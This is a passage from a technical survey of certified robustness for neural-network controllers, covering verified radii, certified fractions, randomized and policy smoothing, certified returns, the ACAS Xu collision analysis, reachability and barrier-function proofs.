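The controller with the wrong sign has the same radius as the one that works, and the controller that brings the vehicle to the middle in one step has the smallest radius. A larger radius isn't always better, because a controller has to react to what it observes. The important questions are whether the radius covers the sensor's actual errors and whether the action was good to begin with.

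*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, builds a broader criticism on the same point. A certified radius is a distance within which the network's answer can't change, whether or not that answer is right. Researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake. That description assumes that the original input was clean and the network's answer was right. Researchers know the right answer in a laboratory test, but nobody does when the network is in use. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a stop sign so that a network reads it as a speed limit, a verifier may well certify a radius around the altered picture, within which the network will keep giving the wrong answer.

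They conclude that a certificate can't show whether an input has been attacked, and that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information to act on. They add that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, by ruling out places to search.

The paper considers the objections that partial protection is better than none and that certificates are research tools for specialists who know their limits. It replies to both that describing certificates as guarantees may lead people to drop other precautions. This claim about how people behave is plausible, but the paper supports it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees.

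A verified radius around an attacked input can still be useful because distance is symmetric. If the received reading is close to the true one, the true one is equally close to the received reading. Suppose a distance sensor reads 0.9 m, its error is at most 0.1 m, and the controller provably chooses the same action for all readings from 0.8 to 1.0 m. The true distance must lie in that range, so the controller has chosen the action it would have chosen with a perfect sensor, even if an attacker caused the error. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate guarantees a constant answer if the attacker can't go beyond the certified distance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this reasoning to choose actions. Its controller assumes that the true observation could be anywhere within ε of the received one and takes the action with the best guaranteed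 worst case, according to the network's own estimates of value. In simulation, this made a pole-balancing controller and a robot moving among pedestrians more robust to noise and attacks.

So the disagreement is largely about whether anyone can vouch for the limit on the error. A manufacturer may be able to for a distance sensor in normal use, but nobody can for a camera if an attacker can replace the whole image. Even with a credible limit, the action the controller would have chosen with a perfect sensor may be bad.

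### What a certified fraction averages over

Papers usually summarise a network by its certified fraction, the share of test inputs for which verification succeeded at one fixed ε. This fraction counts every input in the chosen test set equally. It is not the share of all possible observations at which the network is robust, nor the probability that a run will be safe.

Definitions of the certified fraction differ in how they treat wrong answers. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, and the verifier certifies 60 of those and 5 of the 10 it got wrong. The certified fraction is 60% if only correct answers count as certified, 67% if the misclassified images are also left out of the total, and 65% if all certified answers count. Observations in a control task have no labels, so for controllers the fraction normally includes every decision certified as stable, good or bad. The observations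 also tend to come from recorded runs, in which consecutive frames are almost identical, so a thousand frames from ten runs contain much less information than a thousand unrelated images.

Timeouts and the choice of ε can change the fraction a lot. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on three networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The results for the deepest network were as follows.

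| ε | Proofs | Counterexamples | Timeouts | Certified fraction | Fraction if every timeout had become a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 402 | 313 | 125 | 48% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 102 | 507 | 231 | 12% | 40% |

The true fraction of inputs at which the network is robust with ε = 0.05 is between 12% and 40%. A faster computer or a longer time limit could raise the certified fraction without any change to the network, so reports should list timeouts separately from counterexamples.

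Controllers have an equivalent figure, the action certification rate, which is the share of decisions that provably stay the same. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared this rate with the scores of agents playing Atari video games while an attacker altered every frame. In the road-crossing game Freeway, an agent with a rate of 100% scored slightly lower under attack than one with a rate of 99.8% (30.0 versus 33.35). The first agent also scored 30.0 without any attack.

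In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent with a certification rate of 100% and another with a rate of 89% both got the maximum score when the attack stayed within the ε used for certification. When the attack was five times as strong, the first agent's score fell to −19.75, while the second still scored 21. The agent with the lower certification rate was therefore more robust to the stronger attack, which doesn't contradict the certificates because they only covered attacks within ε.

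### Radii vary between inputs and between training runs

A certified fraction at one ε discards much of the information in the radii, so *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) proposes reporting their distribution. Suppose one network has radii of 0.005, 0.011, 0.011, 0.011 and 0.011 at five inputs, and another has 0.005, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Both have a certified fraction of 80% at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.02, the first network's fraction drops to zero, while the second's stays at 80%.

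In one study, researchers estimated the largest provable radius for each input using a variant of binary search over ε that runs several queries at once. They tested 12 MNIST networks, each on up to 100 training images and 100 test images. For 11 of the networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are much larger. The mean of such a distribution overstates the typical radius, so the median and the lowest few per cent are more informative. The radii for training and test images did not differ significantly.

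The log-normal shape isn't a general law, since most of the networks trained to resist attacks did not follow it. Measuring the distribution also takes a lot of computing time. Even for the small MNIST networks, the search averaged almost two hours per image with two queries running at once. For networks that classify colour photographs and traffic signs, so many queries ran out of time or memory that Bosman and colleagues do not consider the distributions reliable.

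Radii also vary between networks with almost identical accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per query. At ε = 0.007, the fraction of images certified as robust averaged 54.3% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

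Two details of the experiment help explain the contrast. Training stopped once a network reached 99.4% accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. And ε = 0.007 lies where the certified fraction falls most steeply, from an average of 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. A fairly small difference in typical radius between two networks would therefore produce a large difference in their certified fractions. Some of the variation may also reflect how hard the proofs were, since timeouts lower a network's certified fraction just as counterexamples do.

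The differences between the MNIST networks were nevertheless real. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was smaller, at most 11.8 points, but the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31, so the network that looked best on one set of images would often not have been best on another.

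Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of between 2 and 10 percentage points, none with a confidence interval. Those papers used other networks and training methods, so the standard deviations may not apply to them, but an improvement of a few points from a single training run is weak evidence for a method. Le and Cao also object to training several networks and keeping the one that verifies best. This is a fair objection when judging a training method, but it matters less to an engineer who needs one controller, because the certificates hold for the network that the verifier checked, whichever random seed produced it. They don't apply to the next version, even if the engineer retrains it with the same code and data.

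### Counterexamples that are not faults

A counterexample proves that the output can change within the radius, but the new output may be just as reasonable. In some of the MNIST counterexamples that Afzal and colleagues examined, the original 0 already looked a little like a 6, so the network's answer of 6 for the altered image was defensible. They call such cases false positives. They checked one network's counterexamples by hand, and their counts come to 79 false positives out of 695, or about 11% (the paper gives 12.86%). For a network that classifies colour photographs, the figure was just under 6%.

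This problem also arises for controllers, because several actions are often equally good. A robot can pass a pillar on the left or on the right, and a tiny change in the image may change which side it picks without causing harm. Oikarinen and colleagues' training method allows for this by penalising possible changes of action in proportion to how much worse the network rates the new action. The method produced the Pong agent that kept a perfect score although 11% of its decisions had no certificate. For continuous actions, δ similarly determines which changes count as failures. If δ is too small, the verifier reports harmless changes in steering as failures, and if it is too large, the certificate allows harmful ones.

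### From image classifiers to controllers

Most of the figures above, including the variation between seeds, the log-normal radii and the false positive rates, come from image classifiers and may not hold for controllers. The methods for computing bounds work for any network of a suitable type, and the distinction between stable and correct applies equally to controllers. The standard deviation of 28.9 points in certified fraction between seeds may be different for a drone controller, but it is still a good reason to verify more than one training run before drawing conclusions about a training method.

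Controllers are in some ways easier to verify, because many have only a few inputs and a small network. Li and colleagues consider complete verification feasible for simple tasks such as aircraft control. Controllers that use cameras are harder to verify. One approach in the 2026 competition attaches an image-generating network to the front of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network takes four numbers instead of an image: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. A proof then covers ranges of positions and headings, but only for images that the generator can produce.

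Controllers also often receive several recent observations as one input. The region around this combined input includes impossible histories, such as an obstacle that jumps back and forth between frames. A counterexample in that region may never occur in practice unless a sensor fails or someone tampers with the sensor.

Using a verification tool doesn't necessarily produce a verified radius. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied the verifier Marabou to a network that parks a simulated car using laser distance readings. For each of three recorded situations, they defined two forbidden ranges of action, such as strong acceleration to the left. Marabou confirmed that the network's output fell outside all six ranges. But each check used the exact recorded readings, so it established no more than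 running the network once on those readings would have.

They then added random noise to the readings and repeated each check 1,000 times. In one combination of situation and noise, the network chose a forbidden action in 11% of the trials. These trials are useful evidence about random noise, but sampling can't establish a radius within which the network never chooses a forbidden action. The forbidden ranges also had gaps. With another vehicle behind the car, the two checks ruled out reversing with the throttle between 0.05 and 0.5 or above 0.75, so a network that reversed with the throttle at 0.6 would have passed both.

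## What does a certified reward guarantee when observations are attacked?

A certified reward, or certified return, is a lower bound on a controller's return over a whole run while an attacker alters its observations within stated limits. Unlike a verified radius, it accounts for the plant, because researchers usually compute it from thousands of closed-loop runs.

Verifying every decision separately could also protect the return, since the return can't change if no action changes. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that this argument fails if even one decision lacks a certificate. A bound on the return itself can hold even if some of the less important actions change. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle correctly matters much more when the ball is approaching than when it is moving away.

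### Randomized smoothing

Most certified returns rely on randomized smoothing, a technique that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described for classifiers in 2019. It adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines the smoothed classifier as one that returns the class the original classifier is most likely to choose under this noise. Estimating the class probabilities only requires running the network many times, so the technique also works for networks too large for a verifier.

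An attacker who moves the input by a distance B moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by B. If B is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probability of any outcome can't change much. An outcome that has probability p without an attack keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) = 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. In the worst case, the outcome occurs exactly when the noise in the direction of the attack is below 1.28σ. The attack lowers this threshold by B, to 1.28σ − B.

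| Probability without an attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

A smoothed classifier's prediction can't change while the predicted class has a probability above one half. If that probability is 0.9 on the original input, the certified radius is 1.28σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian smoothing noise.

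### One budget for the whole run

Kumar and colleagues extended the technique to control and called the result policy smoothing. The controller adds fresh noise to each observation before passing it to the network. The attacker has a budget B for the entire run, measured as a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance. If the attack moves the observation at step t by a distance εₜ, then

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … ) ≤ B.

The formula for the remaining probability is the same as before, but the outcome can now be any yes-or-no statement about the whole run, such as "the return is at least 150".

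The attacker may use the whole budget B at one critical moment or spread it out. Spreading it evenly over 100 steps allows only B/10 per step, because 100 × (B/10)² = B². A constant error therefore uses more of the budget the longer the run lasts, whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty sensor. A constant sensor error of 0.1 uses a budget of 0.32 in ten steps and 3.2 in a thousand.

Suppose the lane controller u = −0.2x starts with the vehicle at 1 and has to bring it to 0.624 or less after ten steps. Without noise, the vehicle ends at 0.349. Noise with σ = 0.5 spreads the final position around that value with a standard deviation of 0.215, so the controller succeeds in 90% of runs. The strongest attack makes the sensor read too low, especially in the last few steps, and moves the final position outwards by 0.43B.

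| Attacker's budget | Original controller | Controller with noise, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always succeeds | Succeeds in 90% of runs |
| 0.5 | Always succeeds | Succeeds in at least 61% |
| 1 | Fails under the best attack | Succeeds in at least 24% |

The original controller withstands every attack with a budget below 0.64, so in that range adding noise only makes things worse. We know this only because the lane equation is simple. For a neural network with a complicated plant, we usually can't compute the middle column, but anyone with a simulator can estimate the right-hand column.

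### Attackers who watch and adapt

An attacker targeting a classifier chooses one shift to the input without knowing what noise will be added. The noisy inputs with and without the attack then follow two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, which the proof compares.

In a control loop, the attacker can see the controller's actions. The first action depends on the noisy first observation, so it reveals something about the noise, and the attacker can use that to choose the second shift. Kumar and colleagues give a two-step example in which the joint distribution of the attacked observations is no longer Gaussian. The classifier proof therefore doesn't apply, even though the noise at each step is Gaussian.

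The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because some fixed plan for responding to events does at least as much damage. It then works backwards from the end of the run. Once all the earlier steps are fixed, the noise added to the final shifts is ordinary Gaussian noise, so only the size of a shift matters, not its direction. The remaining budget can therefore be moved one step earlier without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this puts the whole budget into a single number in the first observation, which makes the problem as simple as attacking a classifier.

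That attacker is constructed for the proof and may not be the most dangerous one for a given controller. With the lane controller, for example, later errors do more damage because they have less time to fade.

The formula is also the best possible without further assumptions. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which an attack lowers the probability exactly to the bound, and the attack on the noisy lane controller does the same. But the formula can be very pessimistic about a particular plant, because it must hold even for plants where one altered observation ruins everything that follows. In a full game of Pong, which ends when a player has scored 21 goals, each round has little effect on the next. An attacker who changes the observations by σ in each of 21 rounds needs a total budget of about 4.6σ. For that budget, the formula guarantees a probability of only 0.0005 if the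 probability without an attack is 0.9. Kumar and colleagues got a useful certificate for a version of Pong that ends after one goal, but not for the full game.

### From probabilities to an average return

To bound the average return, Kumar and colleagues ran the noisy controller 10,000 times without an attack. They estimated how often the return reached each of many thresholds, subtracted a margin for sampling error, and applied the formula to each probability. The certified average is the sum of the results, each multiplied by the gap between its threshold and the one below.

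Suppose a noisy controller gets a return of 200 in 90% of runs and 100 in the rest, for an average of 190.

| Attacker's budget | Certified average if the probabilities were known exactly | Certified average from 10,000 runs at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 187 |
| σ | 161 | 147 |
| 2σ | 124 | 80 |

The right-hand column uses a standard margin of 1.4 percentage points, which holds for all thresholds at once. Every run in the example reached 100, but the calculation uses 98.6% as the lower bound on the share of runs that would. The formula magnifies this uncertainty as the budget grows.

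For Cartpole, a standard pole-balancing task, Kumar and colleagues used a different statistical interval with a smaller margin for rare failures, which gave slightly better certificates. But no interval removes the limit. If a controller succeeds in all 10,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99.97% of the time. The guaranteed success rate then drops below one half at a budget of about 3.4σ, however good the controller is.

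### CROP, ReCePS and CAMP

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify both individual actions and whole runs. Their attacker may move every observation by up to ε, which adds up to a budget of ε√H over H steps. For individual actions, the controller averages the network's estimate of each action's value over many noisy copies of the observation, and picks the action with the highest average. If the values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the radius within which the choice stays the same is

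(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(best average) − Φ⁻¹(second-best average)).

With averages of 0.7 and 0.5, the radius is 0.26σ. More noise increases the factor σ but also tends to bring the averages closer together, so the best amount depends on the task.

For whole runs, CROP offers three bounds of very different quality:

- The bound on the average return uses only the range of possible returns and the average without an attack. In the example above, with returns between 0 and 200, a total budget of σ lowers the certified average from 190 to 30, compared with 161 under policy smoothing.
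- The percentile bound looks up a lower percentile of the returns without an attack. At a total budget of σ, the certified median is the 16th percentile of those returns.
- The absolute bound comes from a search through every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. It bounds the return of the run itself and not just an average, but it requires a deterministic environment, and the number of sequences can explode.

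Wu and colleagues applied these certificates to nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and the driving simulator Highway. Certified robustness was much higher on Freeway than on Pong, where the absolute bound was above zero only for small amounts of noise and weak attacks. Over a wide range of attack sizes, actual attacks reduced the return to the absolute bound, so the bound could not have been higher there. Some training methods performed equally well under the attacks but had very different certificates.

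In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) compute a bound on the average return by solving an optimisation problem. Their method also covers attackers limited in the total size of their changes to the observations (ℓ1) or in the number of actions they replace (ℓ0). They report tighter 99%-confidence bounds than policy smoothing gives on Cartpole and especially on Freeway, though the advantage shrinks as the noise increases.

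It is unclear how this improvement fits with the proof that policy smoothing's formula is the best possible. The proof covers one threshold at a time, but it extends to the average return. In a one-step game where the return falls steadily as the noisy reading rises, a single attack reaches the worst case at every threshold, so no valid bound based on the same distribution of returns can be higher than policy smoothing's. If both calculations are correct, the improvement must come from a better treatment of sampling error or from finer thresholds.

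*CAMP* is a training method, not a new certificate. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train the network to widen the gap between its values for the best and second-best actions under noise, while a second network keeps the values realistic. They then certify the result with policy smoothing, using 10,000 runs per certificate. On a version of Cartpole where the controller sees five frames at once, CAMP doubled the certified return compared with ordinary training on noisy observations, at σ = 0.4 and for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains were smaller on the Atari games Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist. Training took about twice as long on most tasks.

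| Work | What it bounds | Attacker's limit | Tasks | Certified return compared with other returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Average return, or the probability of any outcome | ℓ2 budget for the run | Cartpole, Mountain Car, Freeway, Pong | Above the undefended controller's return under attack on Cartpole and one-round Pong |
| Wu and colleagues | Each action; average, percentile or lowest return | ε at every step | Cartpole, Highway, Freeway, Pong | Lowest return equals the return under attack over a wide range of ε |
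| Mu and colleagues | Average return | ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget for observations, or number of changed actions | Cartpole, Mountain Car, Freeway | Above policy smoothing's certified return, mainly at larger budgets |
| Wang and colleagues | Average return, by policy smoothing | ℓ2 budget for the run | Cartpole, Highway, Freeway, one-round Pong, Bank Heist | Up to twice that of ordinary noisy training, but well below the clean return |

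Certified returns are usually far below clean ones. Wang and colleagues call the gap significant and say the certified return rapidly drops to zero as the attack budget grows. When they trained controllers without noise, CAMP scored the maximum of 200 on single-frame Cartpole and won 91% of the Pong rounds. The method therefore does little harm to ordinary training, but these scores shouldn't be compared with its certificates, which apply to controllers trained and run with noise.

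Comparing certified returns between papers is also risky. Wang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both used policy smoothing, but their results for ordinary noisy training differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that different software libraries and pixel value scales may explain the difference.

### The noisy controller has the guarantee

A certificate from randomized smoothing applies only to the controller with the noise added, not to the original. Engineers may still be tempted to certify the noisy version and then use the original, because noise usually makes a controller perform worse.

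In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained a network to steer four agents across a simulated grid, with an extra training term that increases the certified radius. The agents then run without noise, so Ahmed treats the certificate only as a sanity check on the training. The evidence about the agents themselves comes from tests. Without an attack, an average of 95.0% of them reached their goals, compared with 95.8% after ordinary training. Under the most damaging of 21 attack settings, the averages were 77.5% and 2.5%. This is a large improvement but not a guarantee, because a better-designed attack might do more damage.

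Policy smoothing draws one noisy observation per step and acts on it, while CROP's certificates for individual actions require averaging over many noisy copies of the observation. A certificate for one of these controllers doesn't apply to the other, even if both contain the same network.

### What the bound leaves open

Except for CROP's absolute bound, the certified returns above are averages or percentiles. With a certified average of 147, individual runs can still score less, and some may score nothing. The bound also comes from sampled runs, so it holds only at the stated confidence.

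The guarantee also assumes that only the observations change. The 10,000 runs reflect the plant only as it was at the time, with starting conditions drawn from the same distribution. If a motor weakens or the road gets icy, the probabilities in the formula are out of date. The guarantee doesn't cover some changes to the observations either. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the attacker can alter each frame when it first arrives but can't tamper with the controller's memory of earlier frames.

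For camera images, the budgets are also smaller than they look. The Atari controllers receive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and the strongest noise that Wang and colleagues used for them was σ = 25.5. Making every pixel in one frame brighter by a single level, which nobody would notice, uses a budget of 84, or 3.3σ. At that budget, an outcome with a probability of 0.9 is guaranteed a probability of only 0.02. Such a certificate therefore guarantees little under ordinary changes in lighting.

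Finally, a high return need not mean safe behaviour: the robot arm in the drawer task could perform well while overstraining its joints. An average can also hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, address this by certifying a measure that gives bad runs more weight:

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)], with β below zero,

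where R is the return and E the average over runs. A controller that always gets 150 scores 150 on this measure. One that gets 200 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest has a higher average, 180, but with β = −0.05 it scores only 46. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bounds in their experiments, particularly for large budgets, but too much of it made the controllers overcautious and lowered the bounds again.

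This measure still depends on whether the reward reflects safety. Policy smoothing's formula works for any yes-or-no outcome, so applying it to a safety specification instead of the return is more direct. Suppose a noisy controller avoids collisions with probability 0.999. Under an attack budget of σ, its collision probability is guaranteed to be at most about 1 in 55, and under a budget of 2σ, at most about 1 in 7.

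## Does a verified network make the whole control loop safe?

A proof about the network alone does not make the control loop safe, because it leaves out the plant. Open-loop verification, such as proving a verified radius, covers a single evaluation of the network. Closed-loop verification covers whole runs of the network together with a model of the plant, and can prove, for example, that a car never gets too close to the car in front. Closed-loop proofs are harder, and in 2026 the standard tools can produce them only for fairly small networks.

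### How small action errors accumulate

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network's steering correction never differs by more than 0.01 from that of a trusted reference controller. Each step can then add an error of 0.01 to the vehicle's position, and the loop multiplies the deviation it already has by some factor a. After T steps, the vehicle can be this far from where the reference controller would have taken it:

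0.01 × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)) = 0.01 × (a^T − 1)/(a − 1), if a is not 1.

| Factor a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.0995 | Just under 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The lane vehicle's factor depends on what the network imitates. If the network imitates u = −0.2x, it uses the vehicle's position to correct part of the deviation at every step, so the factor is 0.9. If it imitates a fixed schedule of steering commands that ignores the position, nothing corrects the deviation and the factor is the plant's own 1.1. With the fixed schedule, the vehicle could be more than 1 from the middle after 26 steps, even though the open-loop proof is the same in both cases.

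These figures assume that every error pushes in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, but the schedule's deviation still becomes large. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01, the deviation after 50 steps has a standard deviation of about 2.6.

Conversely, failing an open-loop check does not prove that the control loop is dangerous. A network whose corrections are off by up to 0.05 would fail the check above, but with a factor of 0.9 the vehicle would still stay within 0.5 of the reference run.

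### The ACAS Xu case

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when to turn. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then compressed an early prototype of the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. That network's output is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

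These networks became one of the most popular benchmarks for verification tools. Most of the work concerns open-loop properties. One such property requires the network to command a turn if the other aircraft (the intruder) is straight ahead and approaching. Even if the network satisfies this property, the turn may come too late, or the network may change its advice a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore tried to prove that the system prevents collisions.

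The task is deliberately easy for the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight ahead at constant speed. A collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation (strictly speaking, this is a near mid-air collision). A real system has to cope with much worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

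Bak and Tran searched backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft had been flying at the same altitude. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that leads from there to the collision. They discarded the states in which the networks would have advised something else, and repeated the calculation for the rest. If no states remain, the collisions in that group cannot happen. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, too far for the system to be active yet, it has found a path from a legitimate start to a collision.

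Checking every possible position and speed individually would require infinitely many network evaluations, because both are continuous. Bak and Tran solved this by analysing a quantized version of the system, which rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. A single evaluation then covers a whole grid cell, so the method needs no bounds on the network's output and works for any kind of network. Whenever they found a collision in the quantized version, they reran the same starting state with the original networks. If no collision occurred, they made the grid finer and searched again.

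The search found real collisions, in which the original networks also failed, usually within a minute. Three of them went wrong in different ways:

- A fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way.
- The aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commands a turn that takes it back into the path. Without the system, this collision would not have happened.
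- In an encounter lasting 159 seconds, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to 180°.

The two angles in the third case represent the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump between them caused the collision. A verified radius would not have revealed the problem, because a small neighbourhood of −180° doesn't include 180°.

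Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft, so Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then proved that the quantized system is safe in this range by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The quantized system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks.

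The proof does not apply to the original networks, even at high speed. To rely on it, an operator would have to fly the quantized version, which might perform slightly worse. The proof also covers the aircraft's positions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer every second, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

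For comparison, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two settings. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, there were 17.07 collisions per batch on average, or about one in 88,000 runs. When they were approaching each other's altitude, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. The simulations also missed whole types of collision. At equal altitude, the slowest intruder in any simulated collision flew at 928 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

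These rates come from starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range, so they don't estimate the risk in real traffic. The counterexamples also don't show that the networks do more harm than good. Such systems are usually evaluated by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them, and a system can do well on that measure even if it causes some collisions. The findings concern a compressed early prototype, and later versions of ACAS Xu may not have the same faults.

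### Three closed-loop certificates

Engineers mainly use three kinds of closed-loop certificate. All three are easy to compute for the lane controller u = −0.2x, which makes the closed-loop dynamics x(t+1) = 0.9x(t).

| Certificate | What it proves about the lane controller | Starting states | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | The vehicle is within 0.35 of the middle after ten steps | −1 to 1 | Ten steps |
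| Barrier function x² − 1 | The vehicle never gets further than 1 from the middle | −1 to 1 | Unlimited |
| Lyapunov function x² | The vehicle converges to the middle | Any, if the lane equation holds everywhere | Unlimited, but with no deadline unless the proof includes a rate |

All three depend on the model of the plant, and none of them holds automatically for a real vehicle.

### Reachable sets

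Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, bounds the actions the network could output there, and uses the plant's equations to bound the next states. Repeating this gives a sequence of sets that contain every possible run. If no set contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe up to the last step. If one of the sets lies entirely inside a goal region, the analysis also proves that the loop reaches the goal.

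*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact sets are usually impossible to compute for neural networks and nonlinear plants. Tools therefore compute over-approximations, which are larger sets that contain the exact ones. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the real system avoids them too. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach that state.

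The lane example shows how quickly an over-approximation can grow. If x is between −1 and 1, then 1.1x is between −1.1 and 1.1 and the correction u is between −0.2 and 0.2. Adding the two ranges gives −1.3 to 1.3, although the true range is −0.9 to 0.9. The sum is too wide because it doesn't account for the controller steering left when the vehicle is on the right. It would be the same for a controller with the wrong sign, u = +0.2x, which does move the vehicle from 1 to 1.3.

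| Method | Bound on the distance from the middle after ten steps |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges for x and u | 13.8 |
| The same, with the starting range split into 200 parts | 0.42 |
| Keeping the relation between x and u | 0.35 |

Splitting helps because the lost information matters less in a small region. But the width of each part still grows by a factor of 1.3 per step instead of shrinking by a factor of 0.9, so longer runs need far more parts. For the parts to be as narrow after 50 steps as after ten, they would have to start about 36,000 times narrower. The number of parts also multiplies with each added variable. Splitting each of twelve variables into ten parts gives 10^12 combinations, an example of what *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the curse of dimensionality. The paper combines forward reachability with a backward search to reduce the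 computation needed.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduced CLIPPER, a tool that first tries the method that requires less computation. This method computes a separate range for each variable at each step, which discards the relations between variables. If the result is inconclusive, CLIPPER treats the repeated network and plant as one large calculation and bounds that, which preserves the relations from step to step. It can also split the states during a run as well as at the start. For the same number of splits, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume on two benchmarks.

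Increasing the control frequency usually improves a controller but makes it harder to verify. Over the same period, a controller that acts ten times a second takes ten times as many steps as one that acts once a second, and each step can add to the over-approximation. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes earlier results for a taxiing aircraft in which the verified region shrank as the control frequency rose. A smaller verified region therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse controller.

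Reachability can sometimes give a guarantee for every future step, whereas a ten-step proof covers only those ten. After one step, the lane vehicle's set shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.9, 0.9]. Because the new set lies inside the old one, the same argument applies to every later step. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use a more general version of this idea, dividing the states into cells and computing which cells the aircraft could enter from each one. They follow these links until no new cells appear, which gives every cell the aircraft could ever reach.

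### Barrier functions

A barrier function separates the states that the loop can reach from the unsafe ones. It gives every state x a number B(x) that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B(x) ≤ 0 after the next step.

The first and third conditions keep B at or below zero forever, and the second ensures that all such states are safe. The proof doesn't require computing the states at each step, so it holds for runs of any length.

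Suppose the lane vehicle starts between −1 and 1, and any position outside that range is unsafe. The function B(x) = x² − 1 meets the first two conditions. For the third, the next position is 0.9x, so the next value of B is 0.81x² − 1, which is at most −0.19 when x² ≤ 1. The proof still holds if the network's correction is off by up to 0.01, because the vehicle's next position is then at most 0.91 from zero.

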